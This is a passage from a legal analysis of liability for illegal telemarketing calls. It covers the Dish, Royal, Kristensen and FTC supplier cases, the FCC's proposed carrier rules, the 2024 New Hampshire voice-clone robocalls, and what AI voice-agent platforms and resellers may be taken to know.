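Dish's contract called SSN an independent contractor, and in some ways it was one, since it had its own managers and payroll and Dish did not tell it whom to call. But Judge Catherine Eagles's May 2017 order in *Krakauer v. Dish Network L.L.C.* describes the power the contract also gave Dish. SSN had to do, or stop doing, whatever Dish asked when marketing Dish's services. Dish could impose new "business rules" at any time by email or fax and end the contract if SSN broke one. Dish owned the records SSN created, could demand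 scripts in advance, and controlled which companies SSN could buy customer data from. By 2010 all of SSN's revenue came from Dish.

Dish also knew a lot about SSN's telemarketing problems. In 2004 its national sales manager wrote that he was hearing many complaints about SSN's calls, and a few months later he told a subordinate to get SSN to sell more. In 2005 a company lawyer wrote that "SSN is a problem because we know what he is doing", referring to SSN's owner. Courts in Florida and North Carolina had issued injunctions over the dealer's telemarketing. In 2007 Dish was diverting part of SSN's pay under a court order to satisfy a judgment against SSN for do-not-call violations. That same year, Dish's compliance staff discussed a class action against SSN and noted that the dealer was doing well and "going on the incentive trip".

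When Krakauer complained, Dish told him that a contractor had called and that Dish was not responsible. SSN admitted to Dish that it had used an old list without removing the numbers on the registry. Since October 2008, Dish had required all its dealers to remove those numbers through a company called PossibleNow. Even so, Dish told SSN only to stop calling Krakauer and never checked whether it had. SSN kept calling him. That summer, Dish promised 46 state attorneys general that it would monitor its dealers and discipline those who broke the law. In May 2010, Richard Campbell made an almost identical complaint, SSN gave the same explanation, and Dish responded in the same way.

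The compliance manager testified that investigating whether a dealer had broken the law was "not my job", and several Dish employees said monitoring dealers was not feasible. Eagles did not believe them, partly because PossibleNow had offered in 2009 to audit dealers for between $1,000 and $4,500 each. Dish bought no audits, though auditing fifty dealers would have cost at most $225,000.

The jury found in January 2017 that SSN had acted as Dish's agent when it made 51,119 calls to 18,066 numbers on the registry between May 2010 and August 2011. It awarded $400 of a possible $500 for each call, a total of $20,447,600. Eagles then found the violations willful and knowing and tripled the award to $1,200 a call, or $61,342,800. She entered final judgment for that amount on April 5, 2018, as Lexis Legal News (2018) reported. After lawyers' fees and costs, each call was worth $812.99 to its recipient,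 according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's 2020 order in *Krakauer v. Dish Network LLC*. One executive testified that SSN accounted for less than a tenth of a percent of Dish's 2011 budget for new customers.

Dish appealed, arguing that its contract said SSN was not its agent and that it had told SSN to obey the law. The Fourth Circuit rejected both arguments in May 2019. Wilkinson explained that agency law protects outsiders, and that a clause between two companies does not protect a person neither of them consulted. Companies are free to hire independent contractors, but if they want the advantages of that arrangement, "they have to actually have one". On the second argument, the jury had heard that Dish knew SSN was ignoring its instructions and kept profiting. The Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to *Krakauer v. Dish Network LLC*,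 a page by Bailey Glasser, the firm that represented the class.

Eagles had given two reasons for tripling the damages, and the appeals court accepted both. The first was that Dish had consciously disregarded the law. The second was that Dish was liable for SSN's willfulness, because a principal is liable for willful acts its agent commits within the agent's authority. The second reason should concern an end business more, because a reseller that knowingly calls a bad list could triple the damages owed by a client that knew much less than Dish did.

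### The government's case

The federal government and four states sued Dish in 2009 over its own calls and those of four dealers, including SSN. After a five-week trial without a jury, a federal judge in Illinois found more than 65 million violations and in 2017 ordered Dish to pay $280 million.

Part of the trial judge's reasoning would have made every end business liable for violations by any telemarketer it hired. The TSR forbids a seller to "cause" a telemarketer to break the rule, and she held that Dish had caused the violations simply by engaging the dealers. The Seventh Circuit doubted this in *United States v. Dish Network L.L.C.* (2020). Judge Easterbrook wrote that hiring a contractor causes calls but does not necessarily cause illegal ones, just as it does not cause the contractor's speeding tickets. He left the question open because the dealers were Dish's agents anyway, even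 though the contract called them something else. The business rules gave Dish complete control over how the dealers performed, and the dealers carried no stock of their own and entered orders directly into Dish's system.

Dish and these dealers therefore counted as a single seller for do-not-call requests, so a household that opted out with one dealer had opted out with all of them. The same reasoning would apply to a roofing firm that hires two marketing agencies, each with its own voice agent, if both agencies are legally the firm's agents. If a homeowner told one voice agent to stop calling, the other would have to stop too, even if the agencies used different platforms and had never dealt with each other.

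The appeals court upheld the agency findings but not the $280 million. The trial judge had set the amount at 20% of a year's profits, and Easterbrook said she should have started from the harm done and applied a multiplier. (He also threw out a finding that Dish had given one dealer substantial assistance, because a company cannot assist itself.) The parties settled before she could recalculate. The Department of Justice's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations* divides the money into $126 million for the United States and $84 million for the states, each exactly a quarter less than in the original judgment. The court entered the agreed order on December 4, 2020, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). The settlement came to about $3 a call, compared with $1,200 in *Krakauer*, so a private class action can be far more expensive per call than a government case.

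### Companies that escaped

Royal Administration Services sold extended car warranties through about 20 marketing vendors. One of them, All American Auto Protection, called two men in Reno whose cell numbers were on the Do Not Call registry. Expecting bankruptcy, the vendor had dismissed its lawyers and lost by default by the time Royal became a defendant, which left Royal as the only company that might have paid.

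In *Jones v. Royal Administration Services* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that no jury could find Royal liable on either ground the plaintiffs argued, even though Royal's dealings with its vendor looked much like Dish's. According to Judge Smith's amended opinion, Royal trained the vendor's staff, approved its scripts, required weekly sales reports, and sent its president to the call center about a dozen times.

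The plaintiffs first claimed actual authority, but Royal's contract banned any illegal marketing and specifically named "robo-calling", and they had no evidence that Royal had ever said or signaled otherwise. They also argued that Royal controlled the vendor's work so closely that it should answer for the telemarketers as though it employed them. The court weighed ten factors, including who supplied the tools, how the company paid and whether the worker had a distinct occupation. Royal did not set the telemarketers' hours or quotas. More importantly, the vendor sold warranties for many companies. A telemarketer first sold the general idea of a warranty and chose whose product to offer only after hearing about the customer's car, so Royal had no control over the first part of every call.

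Royal, which won, and Dish both gave specific instructions. Royal banned robocalls, and Dish told its dealers to follow the law and ordered every list scrubbed through PossibleNow. The companies differed in what they did next. Royal's visitors were assured that the vendor was dialing one customer at a time and respecting the registry, and Royal once suspended the vendor when it suspected a breach of its standards. SSN twice told Dish that it was not scrubbing its lists, and Dish did not discipline SSN at any time between 2006 and 2011.

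*Jones* protects businesses less than it first appears to, however. The plaintiffs did not argue apparent authority or ratification on appeal, and Smith said explicitly that the court was not ruling them out. The Ninth Circuit also asked whether Royal had authorized the unlawful calls, whereas the Seventh Circuit asked whether Dish had authorized its dealers to sell by phone and then considered what Dish knew. A company with Royal's contract might therefore fare worse in the Seventh Circuit than in the Ninth.

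Dish relied most on *Bridgeview Health Care Center v. Clark* (2016), which Easterbrook distinguished. In that case, a small business told a marketing firm to send unsolicited fax advertisements to about 100 recipients around Terre Haute, Indiana. The firm sent those and more than 4,500 others across several states. The business was liable for the faxes it had requested, but not for the rest, which it knew nothing about and which went to people it did not serve. So a roofing firm that gives a reseller a list of 500 past customers has a decent argument that it isn't liable for the extra calls if the reseller secretly adds 20,000 purchased numbers from another state. The argument is much weaker if the extra numbers are local and the firm willingly takes the resulting jobs.

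The defendants in the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018) were further from the sender. Three payday lenders bought customer leads from LeadPile, which got them from Click Media, which got them from thousands of "publishers". One publisher, AC Referral, sent illegal text messages. The plaintiff argued that everyone above AC Referral had ratified the texts by taking the leads. But AC Referral had no contract with the lenders or LeadPile and had not heard of them before the lawsuit, according to the opinion, as quoted by the law firm Severson. It could not have been acting for companies it did not know existed, so the lenders and LeadPile had nothing to ratify.

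Click Media had a contract with AC Referral that anticipated text messages. According to Justia's summary of *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), Click Media avoided liability because it did not know that AC Referral was breaking the law, or know anything that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. Texting people who have agreed to it is legal, so knowing that a supplier sends texts is not in itself a warning sign.

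| Hiring company | Connection to the caller | What it knew, and its response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | Dealer sold only Dish, used its name and systems | Years of complaints and an admission about unscrubbed lists; dropped individual numbers | Liable for every call |
| Royal | Vendor sold for many companies and chose among them mid-call | Assurances of compliance; suspended the vendor once on suspicion | Not liable on the two grounds argued |
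| Business in *Bridgeview* | Ordered about 100 local faxes | Did not know of the other 4,500 | Liable only for those it ordered |
| Lenders in *Kristensen* | No contract; sender had not heard of them | Never became decisive | Not liable |
| Click Media | Contract that allowed texts | No knowledge of violations or of warning signs | Not liable |

Whether a company knew about the violations explains more of these results than how much control it had. Royal won despite having a fair amount of control, and Click Media won despite having a direct contract with the lawbreaker. No company in the table won if it kept taking customers after learning of the violations. But a company that expressly orders illegal calls can't defend itself by saying it didn't know the law, because the order gives the caller actual authority to make them.

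### Through a chain of subcontractors

A business can be responsible for illegal calls even when other companies stand between it and the caller, though *Kristensen* might suggest otherwise. *Bilek v. Federal Insurance*, a 2021 Seventh Circuit decision, concerned robocalls offering health insurance. Christopher Bilek, who received them, alleged that Federal Insurance had engaged Health Insurance Innovations to sell its policies, and that this company had hired the lead generators who made the calls. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the appeals court revived it. According to the complaint, the lead generators used scripts that Federal had approved, along with its name and pricing information. If that was true, they plausibly had authority from Federal, passed on through Health Insurance Innovations.

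The court decided only whether Bilek had alleged enough to continue, and proving a chain of agency is harder. In *Hossfeld*, the same court reversed the judgment against Allstate over calls by a subcontractor unknown to the insurer's local agents. In general, an agent can bind its principal through a subcontractor only if the principal expressly or implicitly allowed the agent to appoint one. If the subcontractor had approved scripts and price lists, that is good evidence of permission. If nobody further up the chain knew about the subcontractor, that is evidence against permission, though the principal could still have allowed its agent to hire whomever it liked.

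### The firm that has never heard of the platform

Suppose the roofing firm pays a marketing agency a monthly fee for a white-label "AI receptionist that also finds you jobs". The agency writes the prompt, buys a list of phone numbers and starts calling. When a homeowner sues, the firm says it cannot be responsible for a company it did not know existed.

This usually won't help, because the platform is not the caller that matters. If the agency launched the calls, it is probably the caller, and the firm hired it. According to Eagles's July 2017 order in *Krakauer v. Dish Network, LLC*, SSN dialed with software from a company called Five9, whose records later identified the numbers SSN had called. The finding against Dish depended on its dealings with SSN, not on who had supplied the dialer.

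So it helps to compare the agency with the telemarketers in the earlier cases. The firm asked the agency to find customers by phone and let it use the firm's name. The firm can also change the offer or stop the campaign, and the FCC thought that a seller's power to supervise an authorized telemarketer counts even if the seller never uses it. The fact that helped Royal most is missing here, because a voice agent that introduces itself as calling from the roofing firm speaks for that firm from its first sentence, however many other clients the agency has. If the voice agent instead calls on behalf of a neutral-sounding "home improvement center", asks about the roof, and passes the homeowner to whichever contractor is paying for leads that day, the firm is closer to Royal's position.

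The platform's identity matters when the platform itself made the call, for instance because its software chose whom to phone. The plaintiff then has to connect the roofing firm to the platform through the marketing agency. Actual authority would require that the firm allowed the agency to use subcontractors. A firm that buys AI calling from a three-person agency has probably given that permission implicitly, since it can hardly suppose that the agency built the software. The plaintiff also has a stronger argument for ratification than in *Kristensen*. AC Referral did not know the lenders existed, but a platform's system stores the roofing firm's name and speaks it on every call, so a court could find that the platform claimed to act for the firm. No court has decided this, and a platform that never looks at its customers' prompts would dispute it.

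Ratification would still depend on what the firm knew. A court is unlikely to expect as much of a small roofing company as it did of Dish, because the company has no compliance department and may see only the appointments in its calendar. Knowing that the agency uses an AI voice is probably not enough, because such calls are legal with consent, as Click Media's texts could have been. That changes when a homeowner tells the firm's estimator that she never asked for a call and that a robot kept ringing her. After one complaint, the firm should at least ask the agency where her number came from. If it only has her number removed, hears the same from another homeowner and keeps accepting bookings, it is responding as Dish did to Krakauer and Campbell. It isn't clear how many complaints are too many, but Dish lost even though it argued that it had received only a few about SSN.

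The most telling allegation in *Lamb* may be that the artificial voice transferred the consumer to a live person who said he was with the lender. If an outside vendor placed that call, someone at Mortgage One had presumably arranged to receive its transfers, which would make it hard for the lender to claim it had no relationship with the vendor. The transfer would also show that the lender benefited from the call. But the plaintiff will need the lender's contracts, complaint records and messages to whoever ran the voice to show that the lender knew the consumer had never agreed to the call.

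## Deciding whether a vendor or carrier knew enough to be liable

If Mortgage One hired whoever made that call, the plaintiff can use agency law to pursue the lender. Agency law is much less help against the platform or the carrier, which sold the caller a tool and a phone line, because a supplier is not ordinarily liable for what its customers do with its product. The TSR's ban on substantial assistance covers part of this gap.

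### What counts as substantial assistance

Under 16 CFR 310.3(b) (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a person may not give "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer when that person "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the customer is violating the rule's main prohibitions. The government must therefore prove that the help was substantial, that the customer broke the rule, and that the helper had the required knowledge.

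The help is usually the easiest part to prove. According to the FTC's business guide *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?*, the help must be more than a "casual or incidental" dealing unrelated to the violation. Cleaning a telemarketer's office or delivering lunch there would not be enough. Mailing lists, automated dialing software, phone service and help with sales scripts can all qualify. A voice-agent platform supplies at least one of these and often several, so it will rarely win by arguing that its help was trivial. The FTC (2002) traces the example of supplying contact lists to its original 1995 explanation of the rule, so lead generators have had notice since then.

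Proving a violation by the customer may be harder with voice agents than it was with robocalls. Some violations don't depend on the technology, such as calling a number on the Do Not Call Registry, calling someone who has opted out, calling a home before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., or failing to say promptly who is selling. But the TSR's robocall provision covers calls that deliver a "prerecorded message" and, unlike the TCPA, does not mention artificial voices. A platform could argue that an agent that composes its replies during the call does not deliver a prerecorded message. If that argument holds, calling a homeowner who never consented, but whose number is on no do-not-call list, might break the TCPA but not the TSR, and the platform would not have assisted a TSR violation.

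A platform that says its agent is not a recording would also need to show that software can be a "sales representative". The TSR treats a call as abandoned if the telemarketer fails to connect the person to a sales representative within two seconds of the person's greeting, so if software doesn't qualify, every call the platform's customers make is abandoned. Many agents open with a fixed greeting, and if the platform generates that audio in advance and replays it, the call begins with a recording. The question seems to be untested.

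The last element, knowledge, decides most cases. The rule applies to a helper who knows that a particular customer "is engaged in" violations, not just that some customers might be. Montes's terms of use helped the plaintiff in *Cunningham* because they showed he was aware of the risk, but that awareness alone would probably not be enough under the TSR. Carelessness is not enough either. Conscious avoidance means having a reason to suspect something and choosing not to learn more. The FTC's guide warns that "taking deliberate steps to ensure one's own ignorance" is an ineffective way to avoid liability, and adds that a company's knowledge can be inferred from its dealings with a telemarketer. In the FTC's view, a payment software provider cannot sell its product with its "eyes closed" to what the buyer does.

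Liability for substantial assistance differs from vicarious liability, which depends largely on authority and control, or on accepting the benefit of a call. A company can give substantial assistance even if it has no say over the campaign and earns only its ordinary fee. Vicarious liability, however, does not require knowing that the calls were illegal. The two theories can also exclude each other, which is why Easterbrook threw out the assistance finding against Dish.

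The TSR does not cover common carriers, such as long-distance phone companies, when they are acting as common carriers. But the FTC treats internet phone companies as covered, and voice-agent platforms are most likely to use these carriers. According to the State AG Report's *FTC to VoIP Service Providers*, the FTC sent 19 of them letters warning that deliberately ignoring illegal telemarketing could bring legal action. The State AG Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, applied the same rule to First Tele, a voice provider, in an August 2025 letter.

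### The FTC's cases against suppliers

James Christiano's business was structured much like a white-label voice platform. He and his companies ran TelWeb, software that could place a very large number of calls quickly. One company, NetDotSolutions, licensed the software, and another, TeraMESH Networks, leased the server space. Telemarketers generally bought access from resellers, Aaron Michael Jones and his business partners, rather than from either company. In its 2018 lawsuit, the FTC alleged that NetDotSolutions had only one dialing client from June 2013 to May 2016, a shell company owned by Jones that resold access to others. The agency said Jones's operation used TelWeb to make more than a billion illegal robocalls a year.

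The complaint alleged that Christiano had known about the illegal calls, or consciously avoided knowing, since at least 2006. The Register's *Hello, this is the FTC* (2018) describes some of the alleged warning signs. Private plaintiffs had sued several companies belonging to Jones and his partner Andrew Salisbury, and Christiano's companies had received subpoenas related to such claims. The government had been suing alleged users of the software since 2006, including Dish in 2009. TelWeb also let customers show a different caller ID on every call, or hang up whenever a human answered so that they reached only voicemail. It seems unlikely that Christiano missed all of these signs, even if a supplier could overlook a lawsuit against one customer.

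Christiano and his two companies settled in 2019. The order banned them from telemarketing with an automatic dialer and from giving other telemarketers access to one, and it imposed a $1.35 million judgment, according to the FTC. That is at most about a seventh of a cent for each call alleged in a single year, compared with the TCPA's $500 per call. The ban probably hurt them more, because they could no longer sell dialers to telemarketers. Salisbury, one of the resellers, faced charges of causing illegal calls and of assisting others who made them. The judgment against him was $2.7 million, part of which was suspended once he paid $50,000.

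The FTC pursued the platform despite the resellers in the middle. If anything, having one client for three years made it harder for Christiano to claim he had too many customers to watch. A voice-agent platform with several thousand resellers has a better excuse for not knowing what any one of them does, at least until someone complains about that reseller.

Stratics Networks sold wholesale connections to internet phone companies and access to a platform for ringless voicemail, which leaves a message without making the phone ring. In February 2023, the Department of Justice filed a complaint against Stratics on behalf of the FTC over tens of millions of robocalls advertising debt relief (Washington Times, 2023). The government alleged that Stratics kept selling after it had been told that some customers were breaking the law. One of those customers, the internet phone company Netlatitude,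 and its president, Kurt Hannigan, were also defendants. Those two agreed to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief*.

Globex Telecom was the first internet phone company to face an FTC consumer protection case of this kind. It had carried robocalls for Educare, a company selling what the FTC called a bogus service for lowering credit card interest rates. The FTC alleged that the two companies had overlapping management, which would make it hard for Globex to claim ignorance. In a 2020 settlement, Globex and its associates agreed to pay $2.1 million, and Globex had to start screening its customers.

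The FTC made a simpler allegation against XCast Labs, another internet phone company. An FTC official said XCast "was warned several times" about illegal robocallers using its services "and did nothing". The settlement order required XCast to screen customers and drop those that broke telemarketing law. XCast said it had admitted no violations and, to avoid an expensive defense, had "agreed to not do what it was already not doing", according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Reaches Settlement With XCast Labs Over Illegal Robocalls* (2024).

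That reply is self-serving, but it points to a weakness in this record. Christiano, Globex and XCast all settled, so the cases show what the FTC considers a warning sign, not what a judge would require the FTC to prove. The alleged facts were also extreme, and none of the cases concerned a platform that received two complaints about a customer and was slow to investigate.

Yodel Technologies ran soundboard calls, in which human operators play recorded clips. This service was closer to a managed voice agent. Dreid (2023), in *FTC Says Co. 'Bombarded' Citizens With 1 Billion Calls*, reports that the FTC accused Yodel of making more than a billion illegal robocalls using leads bought from "consent farms", websites that collect supposed agreement to calls in bulk. The case ended in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*. Yodel was in trouble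 mainly because it was accused of making the calls itself. A reseller that loads the list and runs the campaign is in the same position, so the government can pursue it without the assistance rule. For such a reseller, a doubtful source of consent is a reason to stop dialing, whatever it knows about the end business.

An otherwise neutral supplier can end up assisting illegal calls by doing small favors for a customer. A multistate complaint against a voice provider, excerpted by the National Law Review, alleges that the provider's assistance included supplying phone numbers that helped callers evade caller-ID checks and informally advising at least one business on how to run robocall campaigns effectively. The judge in *Cunningham* gave no weight to Montes's training videos, but advice to a customer that the adviser knows is breaking the law would be treated very differently.

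### What carriers must find out

Carriers have a separate duty under the FCC's rules, and they can breach it without knowing of any illegal call. Under 47 CFR 64.1200(n)(4), an originating carrier must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls on its network, including knowing who those customers are. The FCC has never prescribed particular measures, but it has told carriers they may need to investigate extensively before selling high-volume service to a new customer.

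FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in April 2026 that some carriers "do the bare minimum", according to CyberScoop. On April 30 the commissioners voted unanimously to consider stricter rules in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (FCC 26-27, 2026). Before giving a customer access, a carrier might have to collect a name, physical address, government-issued identification number and second phone number. For high-volume customers, it might also need the purpose of the calls and the internet address they will come from. The carrier would check these details against supporting records and keep them for four years after the customer leaves.

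The FCC also lists signs that should prompt a closer look:

- a virtual office, or a registered agent's address, given as the customer's place of business
- a newly created website, or no commercial presence at all
- no registration in the state where the company says it is based
- payment by cryptocurrency or another untraceable method

The FCC mostly asks questions in the document, but it does propose a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call, because a fine per customer would be the same for ten calls as for ten million. If a careless carrier transmitted a reseller's calls to a bad list of 20,000 numbers, the carrier's starting fine would be $50 million, five times the minimum the reseller would owe under the TCPA for the same calls.

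Identity checks work less well when the carrier's customer is a voice-agent platform. The carrier would find a registered software company with an office and a real website, but learn nothing about the marketing agency that loaded the numbers. The FCC has noticed a version of this problem and asks whether carriers should collect more information from customers that use lead generators, or dialing platforms with weak checks of their own.

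Industry groups had objected in letters sent before the vote, and the FCC responded to several of them. The Cloud Communications Alliance wanted a carrier to be able to rely on checks that another company had already done. The FCC declined for now, saying this could create a loophole and might be as hard to comply with as the checks themselves. For now, then, a platform's own vetting of resellers would not spare its carrier the work. WISPA, a trade association, raised concerns about smaller providers, and the FCC asks about lighter requirements for low-risk customers and a later start date for small companies. The Voice on the Net Coalition and INCOMPAS, another trade group, suggested replacing fixed requirements with guidance that would protect any carrier following it from enforcement. The FCC left that open as an alternative.

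The case for flexibility is reasonable, because a determined fraudster can obtain a company registration and an office lease. But carriers have had a flexible rule for years, and the worst of them have had little reason to apply it well. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, told the FCC that originating carriers earn money from call volume, not call integrity.

### Tracebacks and upstream providers

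A call often passes through several phone companies before it reaches a homeowner. To trace a suspicious call, an industry body overseen by the FCC conducts a traceback, asking each company in turn where the call came from until it reaches the one that put the call onto the network. Companies must answer within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). In November 2026, the FCC cut eight companies off from US networks after they had ignored multiple requests, giving every other provider two days to stop accepting their calls.

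A second proposal, the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), or FCC 26-32, concerns phone companies that receive calls from other providers. A phone company must already take reasonable steps to ensure that these upstream providers are not passing on "a high volume of illegal traffic". The May 2026 proposal would remove the words about high volume and extend the duty to all illegal calls. A company would have to find out who owns an upstream provider, speak to one of its owners or leaders, check whether regulators had acted against it, and then monitor the calls. The FCC also believes the company should look at the provider's traceback history, and asks how easily companies can obtain that information.

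The proposal comes close to defining when a phone company knows enough to have to act. The company would have to refuse or end service once it had an "objectively reasonable basis" for concluding that the upstream provider was likely to send illegal calls. It would give five business days' notice with its reasons, and reasonable decisions to cut a provider off would be protected from liability under FCC rules. This test is much stricter than the TSR's because a company could breach it by honestly missing the obvious conclusion.

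The FCC accepts that these requirements are more prescriptive than its April proposal but argues that they are also more practical, because there were only 10,872 voice providers in its database in April 2026, compared with 471 million retail phone connections. The worst offenders also seem to be few. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, told the agency that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analyzed. But a cautious company might cut off a legitimate provider by mistake, and another might use the rule to hurt a competitor. The FCC asks for comment on both risks.

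The FCC would include businesses that resell internet phone service without owning a network, which could cover some voice-agent companies. A platform that buys phone numbers and minutes from a carrier and resells them to its customers may fit that description. So might a marketing agency that bundles a phone line with its white-label agent. A company that only supplies the software and lets customers connect their own carrier has a better argument that it isn't covered.

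The FCC does not appear to have adopted either proposal by early December 2026. A later document from the FCC (2026) still describes the May definition of a provider as "proposed". In a related action on November 19, the agency voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). The same rules require internet phone companies to make new national security certifications before they get numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). In September, the FCC asked for comment on a public scorecard that would rate carriers on how well they stop illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*).

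### The New Hampshire calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the message and paid a magician, who made it with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Two related Texas companies, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, handled the calling, and Lingo Telecom put the calls onto the network. The caller ID showed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

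The FCC issued its ruling on AI voices less than three weeks later. Regulators could not use the substantial assistance rule against anyone involved, because the calls were not sales calls and so fell outside the TSR. They had to find a different legal basis for acting against each participant.

| Participant | Part in the calls | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Commissioned them | FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024 over the false caller ID; a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate in June 2025 |
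| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | Handled the calling | New Hampshire's attorney general sent Life Corporation a cease-and-desist order in February 2024 |
| Lingo Telecom | Originating carrier | Paid $1 million in an August 2024 settlement with the FCC and agreed to stricter customer checks |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the cloning software | Suspended the account that made the audio; no FCC fine |

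The action against Lingo matters most for other carriers because the FCC did not have to show that Lingo knew what the message said. Carriers grade each call under a caller-ID system called STIR/SHAKEN. By giving the highest grade, an A, a carrier states that it knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number shown. Lingo gave that grade to calls with a false number without checking that the statement was true. The FCC blamed "a failure to utilize reasonable 'Know Your Customer' (KYC) protocols" in its 2024 notice, which is quoted in the April 2026 proposal.

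Lingo agreed to collect each business customer's legal name, proof of good standing, physical address and line of business, with supporting records. Much of the April 2026 proposal follows that list. Those checks probably would not have stopped the New Hampshire calls, because Life Corporation was a real company and could have produced the paperwork. Checking whether the customer had any right to the number on the caller ID would have been far more useful.

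ElevenLabs was in a different position because its software had produced the words. A person reading the text could have seen that it discouraged people from voting, but the company did not place the calls. It could identify and close the account, but did so only after the calls had gone out. A model provider whose software runs throughout a live call could act sooner if someone told it which calls to check.

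The FCC may expand the political exception. In October 2026 it was considering a conservative group's request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

### Warning signs for a platform or reseller

Neither agency has published a list of signs that a vendor or carrier of voice agents knew enough to be liable. The ranking below, from strongest sign to weakest, is an inference from the cases and proposals above about how much weight each would likely carry.

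| Sign | Why it matters | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls people again after they opt out | This is normally a violation in itself | A failed update to the suppression list, if someone fixes it quickly |
| Lawsuits or subpoenas about a customer's calls | They name the customer and describe the conduct, as in Christiano's case | The suit may be baseless |
| A traceback request | It connects a suspicious call to one account | The customer may have a record of consent |
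| Several people deny ever agreeing to calls | The purchased leads may be false | People forget forms they filled in |
| Unusually many opt-outs or very short calls | People may not have expected the calls | A dull offer or a bad script |
| A new company with no visible business | It may be a replacement for one that another platform closed | Every real business was new once |

Opt-out rates are the hardest of these to use. People can opt out of legal calls, and no regulator has set a percentage above which a campaign becomes suspect. The FCC asks in its May proposal whether phone companies should have to end service when a certain share of calls looks illegal, but it doesn't suggest a number. A platform can at least compare similar campaigns. If one roofer's agent has an opt-out rate three times that of twenty others using the same script, the cause is probably the list of people it calls.

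One traceback request or complaint is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the customer broke the law. A platform that asks for the consent record, reads it and keeps the customer has not consciously avoided knowing about a violation, but it will be exposed to liability if it forwards the complaint, gets no answer and keeps billing. The government accused Stratics and XCast of this kind of conduct.

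### Whether a platform can still say it did not know

Voice agents usually work from a transcript, so a platform may end up with a searchable record of every conversation, whereas Christiano's software did not transcribe what people said when they answered. The platform can therefore find out far more than any dialing company could, but liability under the TSR depends on what a company knows or has consciously avoided knowing. The wording of 310.3(b) does not require a company to read transcripts of its customers' calls. A platform that handles a million calls a day and has received no warning about a roofing agency can truthfully say that it did not know what the agency was doing.

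That answer is much weaker after a warning. Suppose a homeowner tells the agent on Monday that she never filled in a form and wants no more calls, and the agent calls her again on Thursday. The first transcript and the second call's log together show the problem. If a traceback request then arrives about the same account, an employee could take a few minutes to search that customer's transcripts for phrases such as "stop calling". A platform that declined to run such a quick search would have even less excuse than Dish had for not auditing its dealers, and a court could reasonably call the refusal conscious avoidance.

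A transcript can show that the agent never named the seller, pretended to be returning a call, or ignored a request to stop, but not whether the homeowner ticked a box on a website or whether her number is on the registry. The platform would need the lead generator's records for the first and a registry check for the second. So a platform could read every transcript and still honestly not know that the consent was false, particularly if nobody on the calls objected.

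Many platforms also run software on the transcripts to summarize calls, score leads or label outcomes. It is unclear whether a label that no employee has seen counts as the company's knowledge. A court would probably look for a person who knew, or who had arranged for nobody to find out. The legal risk is greater when the label appears on a dashboard that staff use. If a platform shows its sales team that 30% of a customer's calls ended in "asked for removal", and the team uses the same screen to sell that customer more minutes, the platform can hardly deny having seen the figure. It would look even worse if the platform switched off the removal label but kept the ones that help sales.

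A platform can have honest reasons not to review its customers' calls. A health care customer may require that it store no transcripts, and listening to calls carries legal risks. Adopting a privacy policy before any complaint is quite different from deleting one customer's transcripts the week after a subpoena. Even a platform that stores no conversations usually has call times, lengths and numbers. Carriers have roughly the same data, and the FCC expects them to notice suspicious patterns in it.

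The assistance rule discourages platforms from monitoring their customers, because a platform that finds violations has to act on them, while one that waits for complaints can avoid liability for longer. The FCC avoids this problem with carriers by requiring them to take effective measures from the start, but a platform that is not a phone company has no equivalent federal duty. Its main reason to look for violations early is practical, since the agent may have called thousands more people by the time a traceback arrives.

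Resellers will find it harder to claim ignorance. A marketing agency with a dozen clients wrote their prompts, chose or loaded their call lists, and probably reads some transcripts to improve the script. It will often be liable as the caller anyway. Even if each client starts its own campaigns, an agency that has read transcripts in which thirty homeowners deny ever asking for a quote knows enough to demand the consent records before the next batch of calls.

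## Checking that consent covers the call

The records the agency gets back may be thin, typically a spreadsheet row with a name, a phone number, a web address and the time someone pressed a button, perhaps with a certificate from a tracking company. A homeowner who sues may have to allege that she never agreed to the call, but she doesn't have to prove it. Courts generally treat consent as a defense, so the company defending the call must show that the row amounts to the right kind of consent.

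### What kind of call it is

The FCC's rules sort artificial-voice calls mainly by whether they try to sell something. The table shows what a business needs in each case.

| Call | Consent under the FCC's rules |
|---|---|
| A customer calls the business and the agent answers | None under the voice rule |
| Informational call to a cell phone | Prior express consent, spoken or written |
| Informational call to a home line | None for up to three calls in 30 days, if people can opt out |
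| Sales call to a cell phone or home line | Signed written consent |
| Sales call to a number on the Do Not Call Registry | Signed written consent, plus either a signed agreement with that particular seller or a recent purchase or inquiry |

A call reminding a homeowner about Tuesday's roof inspection is informational. If the agent then mentions a discount on gutters, the whole call becomes telemarketing. In *Chesbro v. Best Buy* (2012), the Ninth Circuit treated reminders to use reward points as telemarketing, even though the messages did not name a product to buy. So one line in the prompt, such as "if they sound happy, ask about gutters", can change the kind of consent an entire campaign needs.

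A written consent agreement must clearly authorize a seller to make sales calls with an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice, and it must include the phone number. It must also tell people that they can buy from the seller without agreeing to the calls. A click can serve as the signature.

### Whether the consent must be in writing
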